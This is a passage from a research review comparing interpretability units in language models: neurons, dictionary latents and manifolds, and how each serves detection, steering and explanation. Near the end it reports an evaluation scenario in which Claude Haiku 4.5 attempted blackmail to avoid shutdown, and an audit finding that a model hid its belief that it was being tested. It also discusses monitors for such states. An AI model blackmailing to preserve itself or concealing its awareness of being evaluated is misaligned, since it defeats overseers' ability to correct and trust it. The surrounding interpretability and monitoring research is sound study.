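A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few small MLPs, called experts, while one shared expert processes every token. When the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

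Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the actual next token. If it started at 2.0, a 2.9% increase would bring it to 2.058 and lower the typical probability of the right token by about 6%. The 92.2% is a share of activations, not of dispensable neurons, because the strongest neurons differ from token to token. The result therefore measures how concentrated the model's useful activity is at any one moment, not whether anyone can understand the neurons that remain.

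A group posting as inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). The group measured how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
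| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In every family, the necessary share of neurons fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number of necessary neurons rose. The share shows how selective a typical neuron is, while the number shows how long a complete account of one prediction would be. An account with 286,000 neurons would be long. The number that matter for any one prediction could be much smaller, because this procedure keeps neurons with strong activations whether or not they affect the answer. Arora and colleagues found sparse neuron circuits by ranking neurons by their effect instead.

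The group also noticed that Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. When the shared expert is included, the Qwen model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12% if all of them are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into similar groups. The group has not yet checked whether this applies to the Qwen model.

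### Testing written descriptions

Tigges and colleagues also studied what each neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one with far more effect than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and described them in ordinary language.

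A judge model given only a description of the neuron could distinguish passages in which it fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This tests whether the description gets the topic right more than whether it is precise. The description "places in the western United States" is far too broad for a neuron that fires on passages about Colorado, but it would still separate most of those passages from random text. A description that left out tornadoes would lose little accuracy if the neuron rarely fired on them.

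The simulation test is harder to pass with a vague description, because the judge had to estimate the neuron's activation on each token in the range where it is strongly active. The researchers removed the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and measured how much of the damage the estimates repaired. They repaired 73% of the most that could be repaired. For example, if removing a neuron added 0.010 to the loss and the best possible repair recovered 0.008, the simulated activations would recover about 0.006. The figure measures how well a description captures the strength of the activations that affect the output.

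In a final test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, and the neurons fired more strongly on this text than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons, because descriptions that only listed features of familiar examples would have been less likely to produce such strong firing.

All these results depend on the texts the researchers chose. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability is most useful when it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It suggests testing the descriptions on random words, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions), and patterns that a model must learn within the prompt. Newly written text meant to excite a neuron is based on the neuron's description,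 so it is unlikely to reveal what the description leaves out.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) start from the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than from what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the token "John" more likely in two seemingly unrelated contexts, when the text refers to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it refers to the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on what activates the neuron does not mention John.

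Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 2–4%. A neuron always adds the same vector, apart from its sign and size, so it can fire in many unrelated contexts and still count as adding one concept if the vector has one meaning. The 1% measures how often a single contribution mixes concepts, and is weaker evidence of how easily a researcher could predict when the neuron will fire.

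They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The residual stream's axes are largely arbitrary, so the architecture doesn't require layers to use it in the same way. If layers do, a researcher can compare neurons from different layers without first learning a translation between them.

In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with tools that need training. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering vectors. Neurons therefore seem most useful when a researcher has no labelled examples.

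### Superposition in the residual stream only

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons of a well-trained model that is close to full capacity.

One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total, and they all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. With 112 neurons per dimension, their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular to each other.

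Interference is another reason a model might avoid mixing features in its neurons. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosine similarities of about 0.016 in magnitude. If a neuron reads a feature of strength 1 while 100 other features of the same strength are present, the interference is about √100 × 0.016 = 0.16, which a threshold could mostly remove. If the neurons also mixed features, each would apply its nonlinearity to a sum. For example, squaring x + y gives x² + y² + 2xy, and the last term belongs to neither feature. Such errors would enter the residual stream and become part of the next layer's input. Linsefors thinks correcting them would probably take more resources than it was worth.

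Her remaining argument is empirical. VPD, a method that breaks a model's weights into simpler components, found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the neurons were computing more features than there are neurons, one would expect more components. This argument assumes that VPD finds most of the components.

One piece of evidence for superposition in neurons has also weakened. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examines a toy network that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. It shows that the network's advantage came from an unintended mixing of inputs in its training targets, and vanished without that mixing. Superposition in neurons can still occur. *Toy Models of Superposition* includes a small ReLU network that computes absolute values, and its neurons share features when the features are rare enough.

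### What counts as one thing

Every estimate of how many neurons are "clean" depends on how the researcher groups the neurons' triggers. The John neuron has two jobs if the researcher counts the subjects of the texts, but only one if the researcher counts what the neuron adds. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages change depending on, for example, whether closely related idioms in two languages count as the same thing. He considers the exact score less important than why things share a neuron.

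People may also fail to recognise a model's concepts. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks a system's entropy. The direction represents a single quantity, but its triggers would seem to have little in common. This possibility supports Cammarata's view that better tools and more patience will make many puzzling neurons clear. It also makes the view harder to refute, because a flexible enough description can cover almost any list of triggers. "V shapes" is a good description of the InceptionV1 neuron only if it predicts the neuron's response to V shapes that are neither cats nor cars. The simulation and synthesis tests are therefore stronger evidence than a percentage of neurons judged to have one function.

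The count also depends on how far down the range of activations a researcher looks. A neuron for Donald Trump activates weakly for people related to him, and a neuron for the Titanic activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata says including weak activations mostly adds related things. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

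### Facts spread over many neurons

Even if each neuron is easy to interpret, what a researcher wants to explain may involve a great many of them. *Darkness Visible* (2026) found 27 individually legible neurons that route information in a language model's MLP, and classed about 3,040 others as entangled. According to the paper, the entangled neurons encode knowledge distributed across the population, so SAEs should be most useful for them.

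Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are distributed, since they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But they found that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. On this account, a fact is a combination of readable parts. Such a code could hold far more facts than it has neurons, since even a hundred neurons contain about 75 million different groups of five. The two studies may disagree partly because they use different criteria. A neuron that contributes a related concept to hundreds of facts can be interpreted from its output, but it doesn't stand for any one of those facts.

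Direct comparisons in vision models have favoured other units over neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Colin and colleagues compared neurons with learned dictionaries by showing people images that strongly activated a unit and asking which new image belonged with them. Participants found the dictionary units easier to interpret.

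These results count against the claim that neurons are always the most readable units, but not against the narrower claim that they are readable enough in modern language models. Cammarata expects older architectures to be messier. A person who looks at a few images also has much less information than an agent that can test a neuron repeatedly, trace its inputs and remove it. Nobody has yet run the human comparison on the language models that Tigges or Shone and Dunlap studied.

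### Would these tests reveal a continuous variable?

None of the main tests varies a continuous quantity and plots the neurons' responses to it. A neuron could therefore pass all of them even if it is one of many that each cover part of a quantity's range. Suppose a neuron fires when a line is between 35 and 55 characters long. It is inactive most of the time, it responds to one thing, and a short description would predict when it fires. A researcher could describe it perfectly and still not notice the neurons that respond to other line lengths.

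Looking only at strong activations can hide the shape of a tuning curve. For example, a unit might have a Gaussian tuning curve with a standard deviation of 20° for a direction that is present at every token and takes all values equally often. The strongest 3% of its activations would then fall within 5.4° of its preferred direction, where the response stays above 96% of its peak. A description based on those activations would locate the peak but include almost nothing about the slopes, which carry most of the information about small differences in direction. If the direction were present at only a tenth of the tokens, the strongest 3% would extend 54° on either side of the peak and include nearly the whole curve.

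Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately can also make a basis code look like a set of detectors. Suppose a gated neuron's activation follows a cosine over the months, with its maximum in January and its minimum in July. The neuron encodes one coordinate of a circle, and its intermediate responses to April and October are part of the code. An audit of its strongest positive and negative activations, however, would show a clean January pole and a clean July pole.

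Applying the sparsity test to a known variable could help researchers tell the codes apart. In the earlier tiling example with 36 units, the strongest three hold about 70% of the population's squared activity, compared with only about a sixth for 36 pure cosine units. Removing weak activations would therefore distort a basis code much more. Researchers cannot tell the codes apart from the overall rise of 2.9%, because it averages over everything the model does, and continuous variables might account for only a small part of the loss.

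The nearest thing to a test is an experiment on InceptionV1's curve detectors. 高 reports that Cammarata reduced one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten were interpretable, and one "curves and rings" neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This supports his claim that a crowded network generalises instead of mixing unrelated things. But the neuron's tuning for angle must have become much broader, so it carries less information about a curve's angle than the original detectors did. A network can have only interpretable neurons and still lose information about a continuous variable, or move that information into the joint activity of several neurons.

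*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found SAE latents for curve orientations that fell in gaps between those of the known neurons. The neurons may be an incomplete set of units, or the SAE may have divided the same continuous ring of orientations at different points, as the earlier results on dilution would suggest. Counting detectors cannot settle which explanation is right, because both sets could describe the same ring.

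Some continuous variables may not depend mainly on MLP neurons. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads do most of the character counting, and the curve they build lies in the residual stream. An accurate catalogue of that model's neurons could therefore leave out most of the mechanism that counts characters.

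## Choosing a unit of analysis for an AI model

AI researchers could cite head-direction cells as a reason to look for narrowly tuned units, or the mixed responses of higher cortical areas as a reason to study whole populations instead. Either inference assumes that similar pressures shape brains and AI models, and that the same measurement can be interpreted the same way in both.

### How far the comparison with brains holds

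Sengupta and colleagues' theory of localised tuning depends on the fact that firing rates in the brain cannot fall below zero. A language model's residual stream can hold negative values, so the theory gives no reason to expect tiling there, which weakens the analogy between brains and language models. The analogy is closer for InceptionV1, whose neurons cannot output negative numbers, and for SAE latents, although these are non-negative only because researchers designed them that way.

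Differences in noise and energy use further weaken the analogy. Unlike a brain, a model produces essentially the same activations whenever it processes the same input, so a later layer can rely on an axis with very little variance, which noise might drown out in a brain. An activation of zero also usually takes as much computation as any other. However, features that share a residual stream interfere with one another, and this interference acts somewhat like noise when a layer reads one of them.

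Experimenters also record only a small sample of a brain's cells. Posani and colleagues' survey of the mouse cortex averaged about 320 neurons per region, and a sample that size could easily miss a rare type of cell. A researcher can record every unit of a model, so failing to find tuned units is better evidence that none exist than it would be in a brain, provided the inputs vary the quantity the units might be tuned to.

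Researchers can read an AI model's weights and change any activation precisely, whereas stimulating a brain usually affects many cells at once. They can therefore test a proposed unit of analysis directly, which makes the analogy with brains less necessary. The analogy is strongest for methods, because principal component analysis and linear readouts can mislead researchers in the same ways in neuroscience and AI interpretability.

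### Criteria for a good unit

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues separate four relations that researchers often combine when they say that activity represents something. Information theory provides measures for three of them. The entropy H of a variable is the uncertainty about it in bits, and the mutual information I of two variables is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the table, r is the response, s is the feature of interest, n is some other feature, and the vertical bar means "given".

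| Relation | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How much of the feature can an observer infer from the response? | I(s;r)/H(s) |
| Specificity | How much of the response's variation does the feature explain? | I(s;r)/H(r) |
| Invariance | For a given value of the feature, is the response independent of n? | 1 − I(n;r∣s)/H(r∣s) |
| Functionality | Does later processing use the information? | The effect of changing r |

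A unit's scores, and whether it is better than another unit, depend on how the researcher defines the feature. Suppose a model represents eight equally common directions, 45° apart, so that H(s) is 3 bits. A latent that is on only at 90° has an entropy of 0.54 bits, which gives it a specificity of 1 but a sensitivity of only 0.18. A unit with the response cos θ takes five different values and has an entropy of 2.25 bits, so its specificity is also 1 but its sensitivity is 0.75. If the researcher asks only whether the direction is 90°, the latent's sensitivity rises to 1 and the cosine unit's falls to 0.54.

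Invariance protects against mistaking one feature for another. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which red apples tend to be ripe and green ones unripe, so activity that represents colour appears to represent ripeness. Character counts and token counts pose the same problem in a language model, because both increase along a line of text. Varying word length would separate them.

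In a model without noise, the invariance measure is informative only when n is a particular property of the input, such as the token count. The whole input determines r, so if n includes everything about the input except s, I(n;r∣s) equals H(r∣s). Invariance is then 0 for any unit whose response varies at all at a fixed value of s.

Showing that a response is functional requires intervening on it, because a response can correlate with behaviour through a shared cause. Pohl and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers stimulated place cells tuned to a location the animal associated with reward. The animal then behaved in a way that suited that location while it was somewhere else.

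Researchers can test whether a unit in an AI model is functional by checking whether later layers read it and whether changing it has the predicted effect. Anthropic researchers showed in May 2026 why both tests matter. They asked a model for the colour of grass and examined two learned features that were active on the word "green". Both had similar top examples and promoted similar output tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature connected to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

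Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features within each of ten groups of three to five similar-looking features by how likely each was to change an answer. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.446 using the features' top examples and promoted tokens, and 0.355 when it could also see their later connections. Connections therefore help, but the score is still far from 0, so they can't replace the intervention.

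A prediction about an intervention should also be specific. Many changes to a model make its output worse, so a drop in quality alone is weak evidence unless a random change of the same size causes a smaller drop.

When several units carry the same information, researchers should also favor one that recurs when they retrain the model or the dictionary from a different random start. Individual latents often don't recur, whereas the arrangement of points along a manifold is much more consistent between SAEs. A model's neurons don't depend on a dictionary, but researchers would still have to retrain the model to learn whether equivalent neurons reappear.

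A good unit should also shorten the explanation, including the description of the unit itself. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, specifying the six axes that contain a curve takes 24,576 numbers, and specifying ten latent directions takes 40,960. A neuron's output vector takes no additional numbers because it is already among the model's weights. A manifold's main advantage is that it leaves fewer interactions to describe, as in the line-breaking study. A curve that matters in only one narrow task may not simplify the interactions enough to justify the numbers needed to specify it.

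### Editing a value on a circle

A unit that works well for detection can fail when a researcher uses it to change the model. Suppose a model represents a direction θ as u(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ), and a researcher wants to change 40° to 80°. Adding the 80° vector at full strength gives

u(40°) + u(80°) = (0.77, 0.64) + (0.17, 0.98) = (0.94, 1.63),

with rounded entries. This vector points to 60° and has a length of 1.88. If length represents intensity, the model now has the wrong direction at nearly double strength. Adding more of the 80° vector doesn't solve the problem. Five times as much brings the angle to 73.6°, but the length grows to 5.8. The intermediate answer resembles what Ruff and colleagues saw when they stimulated MT.

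Replacing the old vector is exact:

u(40°) − u(40°) + u(80°) = u(80°).

Adding u(80°) − u(40°) changes the angle from 40° to 80° and leaves the rest of the activation the same. However, the researcher has to know the old value, because this difference is the right change only at 40°. Adding it to u(0°) gives a vector at 40° with length 0.53, and adding it to u(120°) gives one at 132° with length 1.63. A rotation by 40° within the plane works from any starting point.

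Suppose the researcher checks the first edit with a latent that points at 80° and has a threshold of 0.94. This latent is a good detector on the original circle, where it is active only within about 20° of its preferred direction. After the edit, its dot product with the activation is 1.77, higher than for any point on the circle. The researcher might conclude that the edit had worked, but a latent pointing at 40° would also give 1.77, and one pointing at 60° would give 1.88.

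Many directions can work as detectors, because a detector only has to separate some activations from others. An edit must remove the old value as well as add the new one, so that later layers process the resulting activation as the new value.

### Steering along curves

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between detection and editing in a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. They gave it lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. They call the model's estimates of the mean and standard deviation beliefs. Average activations for means from 300 to 700 formed one curve, and those for different standard deviations formed another, roughly perpendicular to it.

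The researchers tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Their linear method added half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. The predictions reached a mean of 500, but their spread became much too large. An even mixture of the distributions for 300 and 700 would also be too wide, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. Moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100.

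Linear probes identified the mean with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer, but steering along the difference between two probes' weights also inflated the spread. Blending the weights of several probes along the way worked better, though only between 300 and 500. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that how a model encodes a value differs from how a readout can recover it. They also found that simply adding the curves for the mean and the standard deviation did not predict activations for other combinations of the two. A two-dimensional surface is therefore a better unit of analysis here than a pair of curves.

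In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted one curve to the answers' average activations and another to the model's output probabilities. Moving an activation along the activation curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer. Moving it in a straight line often made the probability jump between non-adjacent days, which they call "teleportation".

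They measured how unnatural an output distribution p was by its distance from the closest distribution q on the output curve, calculated as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). This distance is 0 when p and q match, and an even split between two days is 0.35 from certainty about either. For weekdays, the distance averaged 0.34 over the path when they followed the curve and 0.93 when they took the straight line. Across the four tasks, following the curve reduced it by a factor of 2.8.

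Teleportation is also evidence about the shape of the curve. Suppose the seven days lie on a flat circle, and later layers score each day by the dot product of its vector with the activation. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Wednesday, Tuesday scores 0.62 and the other two score 0.39, so Tuesday still scores highest. If the days' vectors are instead all perpendicular, Tuesday scores 0 and the other two score 0.5. If later layers work roughly this way, jumps between days suggest that the curve bends well out of a plane, as it would in a tiling code.

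The comparison between the two paths is somewhat uneven because the curve passes through the average activation for every intermediate answer, while the straight line uses only the two ends. Bhalla and colleagues obtained smooth transitions with short straight steps between neighbouring averages, so much of the benefit may come from passing through the intermediate values, and the exact curvature between them may matter less.

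Wurgaft and colleagues avoided this problem by testing in the opposite direction. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, months and letters, the resulting paths matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. The match for ages was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line. The search covered only 32 dimensions of the space in which they had fitted the curve, so it could not have found an effective path elsewhere. They also worked at layer 28 of 32, where a close match between activations and outputs is less surprising than in earlier layers.

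Other studies of steering support the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that curved paths helped most on highly curved manifolds in two small models. However, one of its measures was a linear classifier applied to the steered activations, and an edit could fool that classifier in the way described above. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model that leaving the manifold causes the loss of capability at high steering strengths.

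### Matching the unit to the purpose

The best unit depends on whether a researcher wants to detect a state, change it or explain a computation.

| Unit | Detecting a state | Changing it | Explaining a computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Needs no training, but may cover only part of a range | Can steer the model, but changing a fact usually takes many neurons | Belongs to the mechanism, but leaves out the work of attention heads |
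| Latent | Can reveal a variable nobody was looking for | May leave the old value in place | Can add interactions that come from the dictionary |
| Group of latents | Covers the whole range if the grouping is right | Can replace the old value, apart from reconstruction error | Simpler than separate latents, but depends on the same dictionary |
| Manifold | Gives the value as well as its presence, once the variable is known | Best suited to moving between values | Shortest when later layers use its geometry |

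A feature can be used to detect a behaviour without helping to cause it, but choosing one that does help cause it can reduce false alarms. In a fictional scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to prevent its shutdown, Anthropic's researchers examined several features related to desperation. Strengthening one made the model attempt blackmail, but strengthening the others had no effect. The effective feature connected to later features about acting on desperation, whereas the others connected to features about discussing it. A monitor built on the others might raise an alarm whenever a user asked about a desperate character in a novel.

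Fitting a manifold requires a scale, such as the order of the weekdays, but nobody has one for most of the states that matter for safety, such as an intention to deceive. For these states, a latent or a group of latents may be the only practical starting point. A researcher who edits these latents should check the edit by its effect on the model's behaviour instead of by the activation of the same latents.

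A unit can be useful for changing a model's answer but explain little about how the model reached it. For example, moving an activation around the circle of months changes the answer but doesn't reveal the addition that Feucht and colleagues found earlier in the computation.

### Whether a complete list of units exists

Much of the work on SAEs assumed that a large enough dictionary would fully describe a model. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that models represent many features as directions but doubts this stronger claim, partly because a dictionary can always grow by listing combinations. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, six features describe them, but a larger dictionary could have nine latents, one for each coloured shape. At the extreme, it could have one latent for each training example, which would explain nothing.

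Smith also points out that a variable can matter inside a computation without corresponding to anything in the input or output. One example is a counter that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activated such a variable would struggle to name it.

His deepest objection is that some of a model's knowledge may not correspond to any feature. A model could play legal chess without any single component that represents how a knight moves, because the rule might exist only in the combined behaviour of many circuits. Even a model with an explicit feature for the rule would need some mechanism to apply it, and that mechanism can't always be explained by another feature.

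These arguments show how a complete list of features could fail to exist, but they don't establish that current models lack one. They apply to manifolds as much as to latents, since a list of curves could have the same gaps as a list of directions. A list of a model's neurons can be complete, in that it includes every hidden unit of the MLPs, and still have no entry for the knight's move.

Two leading interpretability teams have since stopped making a complete account their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems directly. Smith was one of the post's eight authors. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had aimed to decompose models into interpretable components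 and describe how these interact, but found this difficult. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey attributes part of the change to new needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks without writing out its reasoning, so a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic also has to investigate misbehavior by its models, and those investigations often depend on knowing what was happening inside the model at the time.

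Some newer tools don't require a researcher to choose a unit first. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

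The change in priorities reflects a judgement about where effort will produce results soonest, and not everyone shares the pessimism about mechanisms. Less than two months earlier, Cammarata had written that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability might be far better than he had feared. In November, Tigges and colleagues published evidence for neurons as the unit of analysis, as did Shone and Dunlap.

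Finding one correct unit matters much less for a useful monitor than for a complete mechanistic account. Researchers can measure how often a monitor misses known cases and raises false alarms, then use whichever unit performs best. In a mechanistic account, units that divide the model badly add spurious interactions throughout the explanation. Investigating a particular failure falls between these cases. A researcher might use a latent to find a candidate cause, edit a group of latents to test it, and then trace its effect through neurons and attention heads. Each step has its own test, so the steps don't have to share a unit.
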